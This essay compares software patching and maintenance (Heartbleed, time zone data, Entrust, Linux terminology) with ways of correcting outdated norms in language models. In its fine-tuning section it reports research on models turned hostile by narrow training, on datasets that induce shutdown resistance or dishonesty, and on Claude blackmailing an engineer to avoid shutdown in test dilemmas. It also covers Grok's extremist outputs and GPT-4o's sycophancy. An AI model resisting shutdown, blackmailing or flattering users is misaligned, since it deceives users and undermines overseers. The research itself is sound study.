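CISA's directive would not cover the teacher's report because it has no CVE number. If an agency applied the same reasoning anyway, the term would probably go uncorrected until the next scheduled upgrade, which for a hosted model is usually when its successor replaces it.

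The European reporting duty would not apply either. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, according to ScanDog's *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?*. The teacher had permission and meant no harm.

There is good reason to treat the two cases differently. A vulnerability becomes more dangerous when people learn about it, because attackers can then use it against every exposed machine, but an outdated term does about as much harm the day after it is reported as the day before. If a model puts the term in five letters a day, a 60-day delay means about 300 more letters, however many people know about the problem. The provider can weigh that fairly predictable harm against the time and risk of changing the model.

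Without an attacker, there is also little reason to keep the report secret. The teacher could publish it immediately instead of waiting 90 days, so that other schools could check their letters or add an instruction to the system prompt sooner.

People with bad intentions could still exploit some outdated norms. An employer who did not want to hire parents might choose a model known to mark down applicants with career breaks, and then blame the software. FLARE-AI's question about bad intent would identify such a case, and a provider would have reason to treat it as more urgent than the letter.

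The lack of an attacker also removes pressure on the provider. Ignoring a serious vulnerability risks a widely publicized attack, while ignoring an outdated term may bring only scattered complaints. Any deadline would need another basis, such as how many people the output reaches and whether someone reads it before it takes effect. A fix could reasonably wait for a planned update if the output is a letter that a teacher checks before sending, but it should come sooner if the system rejects job applicants without human review.

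## Patches, and whether a model's behaviour can be patched

A provider that accepts a report like the teacher's has to change the model. A software supplier would issue a patch, but a model provider has several ways to make the change, some much more like a patch than others.

### Five properties of a patch

The Heartbleed fix shows what suppliers and their customers expect from a patch. It was limited, changing only how OpenSSL handled messages with a false length. It was testable, since anyone could send such a message before and after the update and see whether the server still replied. An administrator could reverse it by reinstalling the previous package. Canonical could distribute the same package to every Ubuntu 12.04 machine and expect the same result on each. The fix was also compatible with other patches, so the length check stayed in place when developers later repaired other parts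 of the library.

Software patches sometimes lack one of these properties. The ext4 repair was incompatible with Linux 6.1. It was also only partly reversible, since reverting the code would not have restored a file the update had corrupted.

The main ways of changing a released model can be judged by the same five properties. A provider can edit the system prompt or add a learned prefix, which is a set of numbers that the system places before each user's text. It can also fine-tune the model on new examples, edit selected weights to correct a particular answer, or roll back to an earlier version.

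Testing is similar for all the methods, because a model's answers vary and the provider has to collect many of them. The methods differ more on the other four properties.

| Change | Limited? | Reversible? | Distributable? | Compatible with other changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | No, it applies to every conversation | Yes, within minutes | Yes for a hosted model | Uncertain, because instructions interact |
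| Learned prefix | Partly | Yes, by removing it | Yes, but each base model needs its own | Poorly |
| Fine-tuning | Hard to predict | Yes, if someone kept the old weights | Yes, often as a large file | Later training can undo earlier training |
| Direct edit of weights | Fairly, for single facts | Yes, if someone kept the old weights | Yes, for identical copies | Edits conflict as they accumulate |
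| Rollback | No, it undoes a whole update | Yes | Only where the provider controls the copies | No, it removes later fixes too |

### System prompt edits and the Grok incident

Editing the system prompt is the quickest option. The provider of the teacher's model could add a sentence telling it to use current terms for disabilities, and every new conversation would include that sentence within minutes. But the model might still ignore the instruction in some runs, and the instruction would also be present when someone asked for an exact quotation from an old judgment.

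A few sentences in a chatbot's instructions can greatly change its behaviour. Grok, a chatbot run by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025, after a change to its instructions, it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI later said that the faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours and that the underlying language model was not the cause.

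xAI looked for the cause by removing instructions and observing the results. It blamed several lines, including instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. When that post was extremist, Grok matched its tone. xAI removed those lines and apologised.

The Grok edit was easy to distribute and easy to reverse, but it changed more than Grok's tone. Its effects also depended on the text Grok was processing, which xAI did not write. A well-meant instruction about disability terms would probably do far less damage, but it could interact with other text in the same way. If a museum's prompt asked for the language of 1950, the model would have two conflicting instructions and might follow either.

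### Rollback and the sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them and endorsed poor decisions, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI edited the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published its explanation that May. The update had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

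The changes were therefore incompatible, which testing them separately did not reveal. OpenAI could recover quickly because it had kept the earlier version and ran every copy itself. The developer of an open-weight model could only have asked people to download the old file again. The rollback also removed any improvements in the update, and OpenAI could not withdraw advice that users had already acted on.

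Rolling back to an earlier version is useful when an update makes a model worse, but it rarely helps with outdated norms, because the earlier version's norms are usually at least as old. Restoring the 2025 version of a model would not correct a term that version already used wrongly.

### How a learned prefix works

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) tried to give models something closer to a real patch. They imagined a supplier whose released model has a safety fault and whose next major version is months away. The supplier has access to a safer "reference model" but cannot or does not want to send it to customers. Instead, it sends them a small file that makes the old model behave more like the reference model.

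A language model begins by converting each fragment of text into a list of numbers called an embedding. For Llama-2-7B, one of the models in the study, each list has 4,096 numbers. The patch leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a prefix of 50 extra lists before the user's text. This prefix contains about 205,000 numbers, or 0.003 per cent of the model's size. It occupies the same position as a system prompt, which has to consist of real text, but training can set the prefix's numbers to any values that work. As a result, nobody can read the prefix to see what it instructs the model to do.

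Training looks for the prefix P that minimises this quantity, averaged over a set of prompts x:

KL( r(· | x) ‖ m(· | P, x) )

In this formula, r is the set of probabilities that the reference model gives to each possible next fragment, and m is the set that the old model gives when it has the prefix. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far m is from r. For each possible fragment, it multiplies the reference model's probability by the logarithm of the ratio r/m, then adds up the results. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

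Suppose both models are continuing "our school supports pupils with", and only two next words are possible. The reference model gives "intellectual" a probability of 90 per cent and "mental" 10 per cent, while the old model gives them 40 and 60 per cent. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. If a prefix changes the old model's probabilities to 85 and 15 per cent, the divergence falls to about 0.01.

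Suppliers often cannot calculate this, because a hosted reference model may return only text and not its probabilities. Arif and colleagues therefore approximated it in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collected the reference model's answers and trained the prefix to make the old model produce the same text. In the second, direct preference optimization (DPO), they used pairs of answers to the same prompt, a preferred one from the reference, w, and a rejected one from the old model, l. Training then reduced this loss:

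−log σ( β × [ log( m′(w) / m(w) ) − log( m′(l) / m(l) ) ] )

Here, m′ is the old model with the prefix and m is the same model without it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls when the prefix increases the probability of the preferred answer by a larger factor than the probability of the rejected answer.

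The researchers discarded pairs that would have been little use for training. For toxicity, which they scored from 0 to 1 with an automatic classifier, they kept a pair only if the preferred answer scored no more than 0.5 and the two scores differed by more than 0.3. Both training stages were necessary. A prefix trained only with SFT produced fluent text that was almost as toxic as before, while one trained only with DPO reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

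### Results for toxicity, gender bias and refusal

Arif and colleagues tested prefixes on three problems. For toxicity, they used prompts known to provoke abusive text and counted a prompt as toxic if at least one of 25 answers was. For gender bias, they counted sentences containing a gendered word such as "he" or "her", and measured how unevenly the model divided next-word probability between male and female words. For refusal, they sent 320 harmful requests to models they had first trained to be too compliant. They also tried a short written instruction, such as "Generate safe responses", in place of the prefix.

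| Measure and model | Original | Written instruction | Prefix | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts, Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Toxic prompts, Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Toxic prompts, Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Sentences with gendered words, Llama-2-7B | 29% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Sentences with gendered words, Vicuna-13B | 33% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
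| Uneven next-word probability, Llama-2-7B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Uneven next-word probability, Vicuna-13B | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Harmful requests answered, Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered, Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

The prefix did better than the written instruction in every row, often by a wide margin. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones follow written instructions more reliably, so the advantage may now be smaller. On Llama-2-7B, the prefix reduced toxicity further than the reference model did, probably because the researchers trained the prefix on the least toxic of that model's 25 answers to each prompt.

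The Vicuna-13B results show that patching a norm can change a model's wording without removing much of the association behind it. With the prefix, gendered words disappeared from the model's sentences, but the imbalance in its next-word probabilities hardly changed. Counting gendered words is also a crude measure of bias, because it would penalise a model for correctly calling someone's mother "she".

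The published examples show another side effect. Vicuna-7B had to continue two openings, one about a friend who likes grey and one about a friend who likes collecting. With the prefix, it continued both with the same sentences about a sociable person who enjoys travelling. These sentences contained no gendered words, but they were unrelated to the openings.

For the toxicity prefixes, the researchers checked general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Scores fell by only 0.6 points for Llama-2-7B and 0.1 for Llama-3-8B, which is close to what a customer would want from a patch. Aya-23-8B lost 5.4 points overall, and its score in computer security fell from 66 to 52 per cent. The researchers did not report MMLU scores for the refusal prefixes, and a model that refused every request would also have scored zero, the best possible result, on the 320 harmful ones.

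### What the prefix copies

The KL formula rewards the old model for matching the reference on whatever prompts the supplier chose. Because the formula doesn't describe the fault, the supplier can limit the change only by choosing the prompts and filtering the answers. The method can transfer good behaviour from one model to another but can't be used to determine what good behaviour is, so the supplier must already have a model it considers better.

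The reference model can be unrelated to the old one. When Arif and colleagues used a detoxified Aya-23 as the reference for Llama-2, the prefix left 8.3 per cent of prompts toxic, compared with 18.3 per cent when the reference was a detoxified Llama-2. Somebody with a suitable reference could therefore correct an old open-weight model after its makers had abandoned it.

The provider of the teacher's model might use its newest model as the reference. That model writes "intellectual disability", but it may also handle jokes and late-night messages differently. If the provider trained the prefix on all kinds of conversation, the prefix would copy those habits too. The provider could instead use only letters from schools, and keep only pairs in which one answer contained the old term and the other did not. Even then, the two letters in a pair might differ in length, warmth or formality, and the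 prefix could learn those differences along with the term. The training method also doesn't determine whether the newer model's norms are better, so the provider has to judge that separately.

The prefix is easy to distribute because its file is 4.71 megabytes, compared with about 13 gigabytes for Llama-2-7B. Training it took 1,079 examples and about 1.7 hours of processor time. A customer can remove it at any time to get the old model back. But a prefix made for Llama-2 will not work on Llama-3, and it may work less well on a copy that someone has fine-tuned. Customers of a hosted model usually cannot add a prefix because they can only send text, so the provider would have to add it.

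### Combined patches

Software users expect to install this month's fix without losing last month's. Arif and colleagues tested whether fixes to Llama-2-7B can be combined in this way, using prefixes for toxicity and gender bias. They tried three methods: averaging the numbers in two separately trained prefixes, training a second prefix to work beside the first, and training a single prefix on toxicity and then on bias. When training for bias, they mixed in some of the toxicity examples to reduce forgetting.

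| Prefixes on Llama-2-7B | Toxic prompts | Sentences with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity only | 43% | 70% |
| Both, averaged | 100% | 60% |
| Both, side by side | 83% | 15% |
| One prefix, trained on each problem in turn | 58% | 3% |

Averaging eliminated the effect of the toxicity fix. The other two methods kept some of it, but every combination was worse on toxicity than the toxicity prefix alone. That prefix left 43 per cent of prompts toxic in this experiment, compared with 12.5 per cent in the main test on the same model, so it is safer to compare figures within one experiment than between experiments.

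Adding refusal as a third problem made the forgetting worse. After training on all three in turn, 85 per cent of prompts again produced toxic responses, and with three prefixes side by side the figure was 93 per cent. Safe answers on refusal, the last problem in the sequence, reached 94 and 100 per cent. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that simple concatenation combines specialist prefixes into one patch for several risks.

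Poor compatibility between patches would be a serious problem for correcting norms, because norms keep changing. A provider might correct a disability term in 2026 and advice about late messages in 2027, then find that the second correction had brought the old term back. After each new patch, it would have to repeat every earlier test and perhaps retrain a single prefix on all the corrections so far.

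### Direct editing of a model's answers

Researchers have also tried to correct a model's individual answers by changing its weights. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), the computer scientist Eric Mitchell explained that this is harder than fixing a bug in source code because nobody knows which of a model's billions of weights to change when it makes a mistake. If the edit changes too little, the model gives the new answer only to one exact wording of the question. If it changes too much, the model may name Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, when someone asks about the prime minister of India.

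Mitchell and his colleagues developed MEND, a method for making individual corrections to a model. Ordinary training calculates how each weight should move to make a desired answer more likely, and MEND filters that information to find the weights that matter for one correction. It worked on models with more than 10 billion weights, but edits began to conflict as the researchers added more. An edited model also often failed to apply a new fact to related questions, which researchers call ripple effects. It might name Sunak as prime minister and still list Boris Johnson's children when asked about the prime minister's family.

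Other methods leave the weights alone and keep corrections in a separate store, which Mitchell compared to a notebook in a student's back pocket. Microsoft Research (2023) described one such method, GRACE. When a model makes a mistake, GRACE saves the internal numbers that the input produced at one layer and learns replacements that lead to the right answer. If a later input produces numbers within a set distance of the saved ones, GRACE substitutes the replacements. It corrected 1,000 answers in a row with 137 stored entries, and deleting an entry undoes its correction.

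One GRACE experiment resembled the problem of changing norms. The researchers tested a model trained to classify US Supreme Court documents from before 1992 on later ones, for which the correct labels had changed. The model's old labels had been right when it learned them, much as "mental retardation" was once the standard clinical term. GRACE could update the model, but each document had an agreed new label. A letter to parents can be worded in many acceptable ways, and there is no official list of them.

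GRACE's success also depended on the distance setting. With a small distance, it mostly memorised individual corrections. A larger distance covered more rephrased questions, but accuracy on earlier corrections fell to about 90 per cent at most of the layers tested. A request for a new letter about disability and a request to quote an old one contain many of the same words, so they may produce similar numbers inside the model. A distance large enough to cover every request for a new letter might change the quotation too.

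Mitchell wanted to edit attitudes as well as facts. He mentioned a public chatbot that was consistently negative about vaccines and suggested making it a little more positive, but said this was "not as clear-cut as a factual update". He also hoped that editing would let developers update models when people's values changed. By 2023, researchers hoped to patch models' attitudes and values, though the methods they had tested worked best on questions with short, agreed answers.

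Recent research casts doubt on whether an edit removes the old behaviour. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) examined open-weight models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which is a serious weakness when the knowledge is dangerous. A provider replacing an outdated term would want the model to keep some knowledge of it, so that the model can still understand old documents. But the model might start using the term again after further training or in response to an unusual request, so the provider would need to test for it again.

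### How far fine-tuning spreads

To correct the disability term, a provider could fine-tune the model on a few hundred school letters that use current terms. In the past two years, researchers have studied what else such training might change, and some of their results are surprising.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. When they then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect did not appear when they changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was the same, so the broad change must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's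 intentions.

A later study by the same group is more relevant to outdated norms. It found that training on outdated bird names can lead a model to respond as if it were in the 19th century (cited in Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*). Old vocabulary seems to be linked inside the model with much else from the same period, so training on new vocabulary might also modernise its answers on other subjects. That could be welcome, but the change would not be limited, and the provider would have no list of what had changed.

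Ye and colleagues searched for more cases like this. They used automated methods to build 6,575 small datasets that read like ordinary training data but caused one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if in the 19th century. One consisted of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. About 72 per cent of the datasets caused the intended behaviour in all five other models the researchers tried.

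Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and predict the side effects of training on them. The 21 whose answers counted were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86 per cent, though much of its success came from repeatedly choosing one common side effect. Providers might therefore use a model to screen training data before a patch. Because Ye and colleagues set out to find surprising datasets, their collection does not show how often ordinary training data has unexpected side effects. But they report an accidental case, in which a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest and Anthropic discovered this only after release.

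Training can also generalise too narrowly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so the test results overstated how well the model behaved.

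The researchers got better results from a different dataset, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations improved the model as much as 85 million tokens of test-like situations had, and the model also did better in the broader audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. The researchers concluded that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can be more effective than demonstrations alone.

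This is a problem for anyone who wants a patch, because a patch is supposed to leave distant behaviour alone. Kutasov and colleagues counted it as a success when training changed behaviour far from the examples. With the ten o'clock message, a provider would want training to change the model's advice in some related cases but not others. Training only on messages sent at ten might not change the advice about weekend calls, while teaching the principle that managers should respect their staff's free time might also lead the model to discourage a nurse's manager from phoning about an emergency shift.

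Providers cannot yet reliably control how far a change spreads. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In Betley's results, training spread much further than its subject suggested. These findings are compatible, because the subject of the training examples is a poor guide to what will change.

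The same examples can also affect models differently. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two models on documents about different behaviour specifications, one for each model, and then gave both identical alignment training. The models ended up with different values. A supplier therefore could not assume that corrective examples tested on one model would work the same way on another.

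Researchers have made progress on faults they can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor. The best methods reduced the faults significantly, largely preserved general ability, and also worked on larger models and on a test the agents had not used. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

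Agents might find a fix for an outdated norm just as quickly if it had a good test. The ten faults in Chen's study already had public tests, but a provider correcting a disability term would first have to write one.

### A test list for one replaced term

Suppose the provider of the teacher's model changes it, by whatever method, to write "intellectual disability" instead of the term that Rosa's Law removed from federal statutes. The provider then needs to check that the model uses the new term where it should and keeps the old one where it belongs.

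| Test | Example request | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| New usage | Tell parents how our school in Ohio supports pupils with Down's syndrome | Current terms throughout |
| Quotation | Quote the main holding of *Atkins v. Virginia* | The court's exact words, including the old term |
| Historical texts | Summarise the 1962 report of the President's Panel on Mental Retardation | The panel's real name, with current terms in the model's own sentences |
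| Other languages | Write the letter to parents in Spanish | "Discapacidad intelectual", not "retraso mental" |
| Unrelated answers | Explain how a flame retardant works | The same content and quality as before |

The requests for new usage should not contain either term, because a model may repeat the user's wording. They should also vary in form, because a model that has learned to use the new term in letters may still use the old one in a spreadsheet heading or a job advertisement.

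Testing the model on quotations and historical texts would show whether a change had suppressed a word everywhere, as the gender-bias prefix seems to have done. Fiction would be a useful test too, since a doctor in a novel set in 1960 would use the term of the time.

Other languages need separate tests because their terms changed at different times and have different associations, so a fix that works in English may work less well in Spanish. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) used 300,000 real conversations to measure, among other things, how the values Claude expresses vary with the language. Terms also differ within English. British health services usually say "learning disability", so a letter for a school in Leeds should not switch to the American term.

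To check unrelated answers, the provider should include some requests that contain similar words, such as the one about flame retardants, and many that do not. An exam like MMLU would detect a loss of knowledge like Aya-23's but not a model that gave the same description of every friend, so people also need to read some of the answers. Because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, the provider should first run the old version twice and measure how much the answers differ. Only larger differences are likely to come from the change.

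The number of samples matters as well. The teacher found the old term in 34 of 100 letters. If the provider repeats the test after the change and finds the term in none of 100 letters, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A service that writes 10,000 such letters a year might then produce up to 300 with the old term. To show that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the provider would need about 3,000 letters, none containing the old term.

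The provider should write the list before it makes the change and keep many of the requests out of the training data. Otherwise the model could pass the test and still use the old term elsewhere, a problem similar to the one Kutasov and colleagues saw with their fictional dilemmas.

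## Software updates that follow decisions made in the world

Replacing one term in a model takes so much testing because training has mixed that term with everything else the model learned. Programmers avoid this problem for some facts they expect people to change. They keep those facts in a separate table, which the program reads as it runs, and update the table without changing the program. Such an update is a very pure example of adaptive maintenance, since the software had no fault until somebody decided to change a fact.

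### From a decision in Alberta to an update for Ubuntu 16.04

Most computers keep universal time internally and convert it to local time with the time zone database, a free table of the clock rules for places around the world. Volunteers have maintained it since the 1980s. *Procedures for Maintaining the Time Zone Database* (Lear and Eggert, 2012), written when the database's founder was about to retire, describes how the work should continue. A coordinator decides on each change after discussion on a public mailing list. The steering group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, confirms who holds the post.

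The coordinator is responsible for assessing "what the average person on street would think the time actually is" and must not set time zone policy. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can raise it with the coordinator, then the mailing list, and finally the steering group. An appeal to the steering group succeeds only if the decision was materially wrong and caused material harm.

In 2026 the Canadian province of Alberta decided to stay on daylight saving time permanently. The change became law on 18 June, and the maintainers of the time zone database added it to a release in July. IANA (2026), which distributes the database, explained that the entry would temporarily date the change to 1 November, when Albertans would otherwise have put their clocks back, because some other software could not yet handle the legal date. The maintainers expected the neighbouring Northwest Territories to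 do the same, but that decision was not yet official, so they added the new rule as a comment, which programs ignore, that they could activate later.

The update went to every supported version of Ubuntu back to 16.04 LTS, according to OMG! Ubuntu (2026). The developers of PostgreSQL, a database program, added the same data to their old versions back to version 14 (Lane, 2026, *Update time zone data files to tzdata release 2026c*).

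Ubuntu's *Package-specific notes* describe how maintainers update time zone data on old systems. They leave each version's own package in place and replace only the data inside it. To test an update, they print the clock changes for one affected place before and after installing it, and the update passes if the two lists differ. They also send the update to computers that accept only security updates, because two machines disagreeing about the time could be disastrous. Ubuntu's LTS versions therefore already receive one kind of update that is neither a security fix nor a new feature.

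Ubuntu's maintainers still refuse changes that old systems do not need. According to Ubuntu's *tzdata 2024b release*, they accepted the release's corrections for Mexico, Mongolia and Portugal but reversed its treatment of some obsolete time zone names to keep them the same in stable versions.

### Lebanon's two times in March 2023

On 23 March 2023, Lebanon's caretaker prime minister postponed the start of daylight saving time from that weekend to 20 April, after the speaker of parliament asked him to make Ramadan easier to observe. The maintainers of the time zone database released an update the same day. But the education ministry, the Maronite church and two news channels ignored the announcement, some arguing that it was unlawful without the cabinet's approval. Google's devices applied the postponement, but Apple's did not. Beirut airport listed two times for each departure.

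The database usually follows "consensus on the ground", but in Lebanon there was none. Paul Eggert, the coordinator, explained his solution in a message that James (2023) forwarded as *Proposal to revert 2023b's Lebanon data changes*. Eggert considered giving Lebanon two zones but thought this would cause more problems than it solved. He restored the old data, which followed the cabinet's standing decision, and recorded the prime minister's announcement in a comment. A similar dispute in Rio de Janeiro in 1993 provided a precedent. The prime minister soon backed down.

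The dispute over Lebanon's clock change lasted only a few days, less time than many updates take to arrive. In Itani's *Lebanon will not spring forward this weekend* (2023), Eggert warns that many suppliers test new time zone data for a week or more before releasing it. The maintainers ask governments to announce changes at least a year ahead.

### How Europe/Kiev became Europe/Kyiv

Each time zone has a name, usually a continent and a city, that programs use to find its rules. Until 2022, the name for Kyiv's zone was "Europe/Kiev", from the Russian form of the city's name. In *Change Request*, Leskiv (2022) asked the maintainers to replace it with "Europe/Kyiv", noting that they had already changed "Calcutta" to "Kolkata".

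People on the mailing list had argued for years about whether to change the spelling "Kiev". One member said he had opposed the change while English-language media still used that spelling, but now supported it because the media had switched. Wollman (2022) argued that only English speakers' usage could decide the spelling, and that neither a state nor an organised campaign on a technical mailing list had any authority over it. He also thought the new spelling did not justify a release by itself.

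The tz database changed its spelling of "Kiev" to "Kyiv" in August 2022, in the same release as new clock rules for Chile and Iran. In *2022b release of tz code and data available*, Eggert (2022) explained that "Kyiv" was now more common in English. He kept the spelling of other Ukrainian places because English usage had not demonstrably changed for them.

The old name, "Europe/Kiev", still works. The database's guidelines, which Debian distributes with the data, require maintainers to keep a replaced spelling as a link to the new one. Without that link, any program set to the old name could have failed after the update. But a Python library that carried its own older copy of the database did not recognise the new name, "Europe/Kyiv". Basak (2022), in *UnknownTimeZoneError*, suggested going back to the old name until someone updated the library.

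This spelling change is much closer to an outdated term in a model than Alberta's clocks are. No law fixed the English spelling or set a date for the change, so the maintainers had to judge when usage had changed enough. Their decision also depended heavily on whose usage counted. The database follows local people for clock rules, but for names it follows English speakers everywhere, most of whom have never been to Ukraine. A similar test for disability terms would follow the majority's vocabulary and could keep a word for years after the people it describes had asked others to stop using it.

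### How browsers stopped trusting Entrust

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate that confirms the site's identity. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate, and the browser accepts it only if the browser's maker has put that company on its list of trusted authorities. Google adds and removes authorities for its Chrome browser "at its sole discretion", and its policy requires each one's value to users to exceed the risk of keeping it.

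Entrust, an established authority, lost its place among trusted certificate authorities in 2024. In a public letter that spring, Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, listed incidents in which Entrust had issued certificates that broke the industry's rules. Mozilla considered the mistakes fairly minor. It objected more to Entrust's response, which included deliberately continuing to issue faulty certificates and long delays in cancelling them. The rules require cancellation within 24 hours or five days, depending on the fault. In one earlier case, Entrust had put the wrong state or locality into 322 certificates and missed the deadline after eight customers pushed back.

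Mozilla asked Entrust for a detailed report by 7 June and invited the public to comment on it. Mike Shaver, one of the commenters, found that the report repeated some of Entrust's 2020 promises almost word for word. When someone suggested that Mozilla should require certificate authorities to include automated renewal in their service, another participant replied that customers could punish Entrust by leaving and that Mozilla should not interfere in the market. Shaver answered that an authority's first responsibility is to the web's users rather than to its customers. Someone else doubted that the authority's shareholders would agree.

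Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced Chrome's decision about Entrust on 27 June, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Mozilla followed on 31 July. Wilson (2024) wrote in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new commitments were not meaningfully different from those it had broken. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust said it was disappointed and attributed the incidents to its misinterpretation of the requirements.

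Chrome and Firefox kept accepting Entrust's existing certificates until they expired, but Chrome rejected those issued after 11 November 2024 and Firefox those issued after 30 November. Because no certificate could last more than 398 days, Mozilla could delete Entrust from its list from 2 January 2026. This gave website owners time to find another authority. A company that still trusted Entrust for its internal network could override Chrome's decision on its own computers.

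The phased removal worked less well outside browsers. Many other programs use copies of Mozilla's list, and Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, found that the usual format for those copies cannot record a cut-off date, so copying the list drops the date. Most of the copies he surveyed would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while a few would reject even the old ones.

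Google announced the removal of two more authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, in May 2025. Mozilla also withdraws trust based on age, regardless of an authority's conduct. Under its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, an authority's root certificate, which is the basis for trusting all its others, loses its trust for websites once its cryptographic key is more than 15 years old.

### New terms in Linux, Git and MySQL

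Programmers have long called a device or program that controls another the "master" and the one it controls the "slave", and used "blacklist" for a list of things to block. In July 2020, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, accepted a rule proposed by Intel engineer Dan Williams against introducing these terms in new names and documentation. The kernel's style guide suggests replacements such as "primary" and "secondary" for "master" and "slave", and "denylist" for "blacklist".

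The rule allows a new use of the terms when it is needed to keep an existing interface working for other programs, or when a hardware or communication standard already required the terms in 2020. For newer standards, developers should translate the terms where they can.

Supporters argued that slavery was a poor source of everyday labels, and that a word like "denylist" is clearer, particularly to people who learned English as a second language. Opponents answered that "blacklist" had no racial origin, that renaming did nothing for the people it was meant to help, and that mixing old and new terms would make code harder to search. Evidence about the history of "blacklist" could not settle the dispute, because many supporters cared about how the word sounds now.

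Git, the program that most developers use to track changes to code, named the first branch of each new project "master". In July 2020 its developers added a setting that lets users choose another name. GitHub switched to "main" for new projects that October and left existing ones as they were. Git's developers later chose "main" as the built-in default for version 3.0, a release they had set aside for changes that might disrupt older habits and scripts.

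The makers of the database program MySQL went further. In 2020 they began adding commands with the word "replica" alongside the old ones with "slave", and both worked. They removed many of the old commands in version 8.4, released in 2024. Administrators had several years to update their scripts, but any that still used the removed commands stopped working on the new version.

### Who decides, and what happens to old entries

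| | Time zone database | Trusted certificate authorities | Terms in the Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The coordinator | Each browser maker | Torvalds and other maintainers |
| Evidence | Official decisions and local practice; English usage for names | Written rules and public incident reports | Arguments about meaning, clarity and cost |
| Dissent | Mailing list, then a formal appeal | Public comment; companies can override the list locally | Mailing list |
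| Old names and data | Old names become links; past clock rules stay in the table | Existing certificates work until they expire | Existing interfaces keep their terms |

In all three cases, people can change a rule without changing most of the software, and they protect those who relied on the old rule. The kernel's rule differs from the two tables because it is in a style guide that only people read, and they have to decide whether a word falls under the rule or one of its exceptions. A computer applies the time zone database exactly.

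### A separate document for a model's norms

A provider could keep some of a model's norms in a document that the model reads as it works. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are separate documents, but the companies use them largely in training, so most edits affect only models trained afterwards. A document that the model reads as it works would be more like the time zone database, because a new entry would apply to the next conversation, even on an old model.

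The provider could include the whole document in the system prompt, or have a search tool add only the entries that seem relevant. The details in the two example entries below are invented, except for the date of Rosa's Law.

| Field | Disability terms | Late messages |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Write "intellectual disability" | Suggest waiting until morning |
| Where it applies | New letters for US schools | Office staff with regular hours |
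| In force from | 5 October 2010 | 2026, approximately |
| Evidence | Rosa's Law and professional usage | A survey of office workers |
| Exceptions | Quotations, official names, historical fiction | Emergencies |
| Review by | 2031 | 2028 |

The last field borrows from Mozilla's 15-year limit. Nobody would have to prove that an entry was wrong before someone looked at it again.

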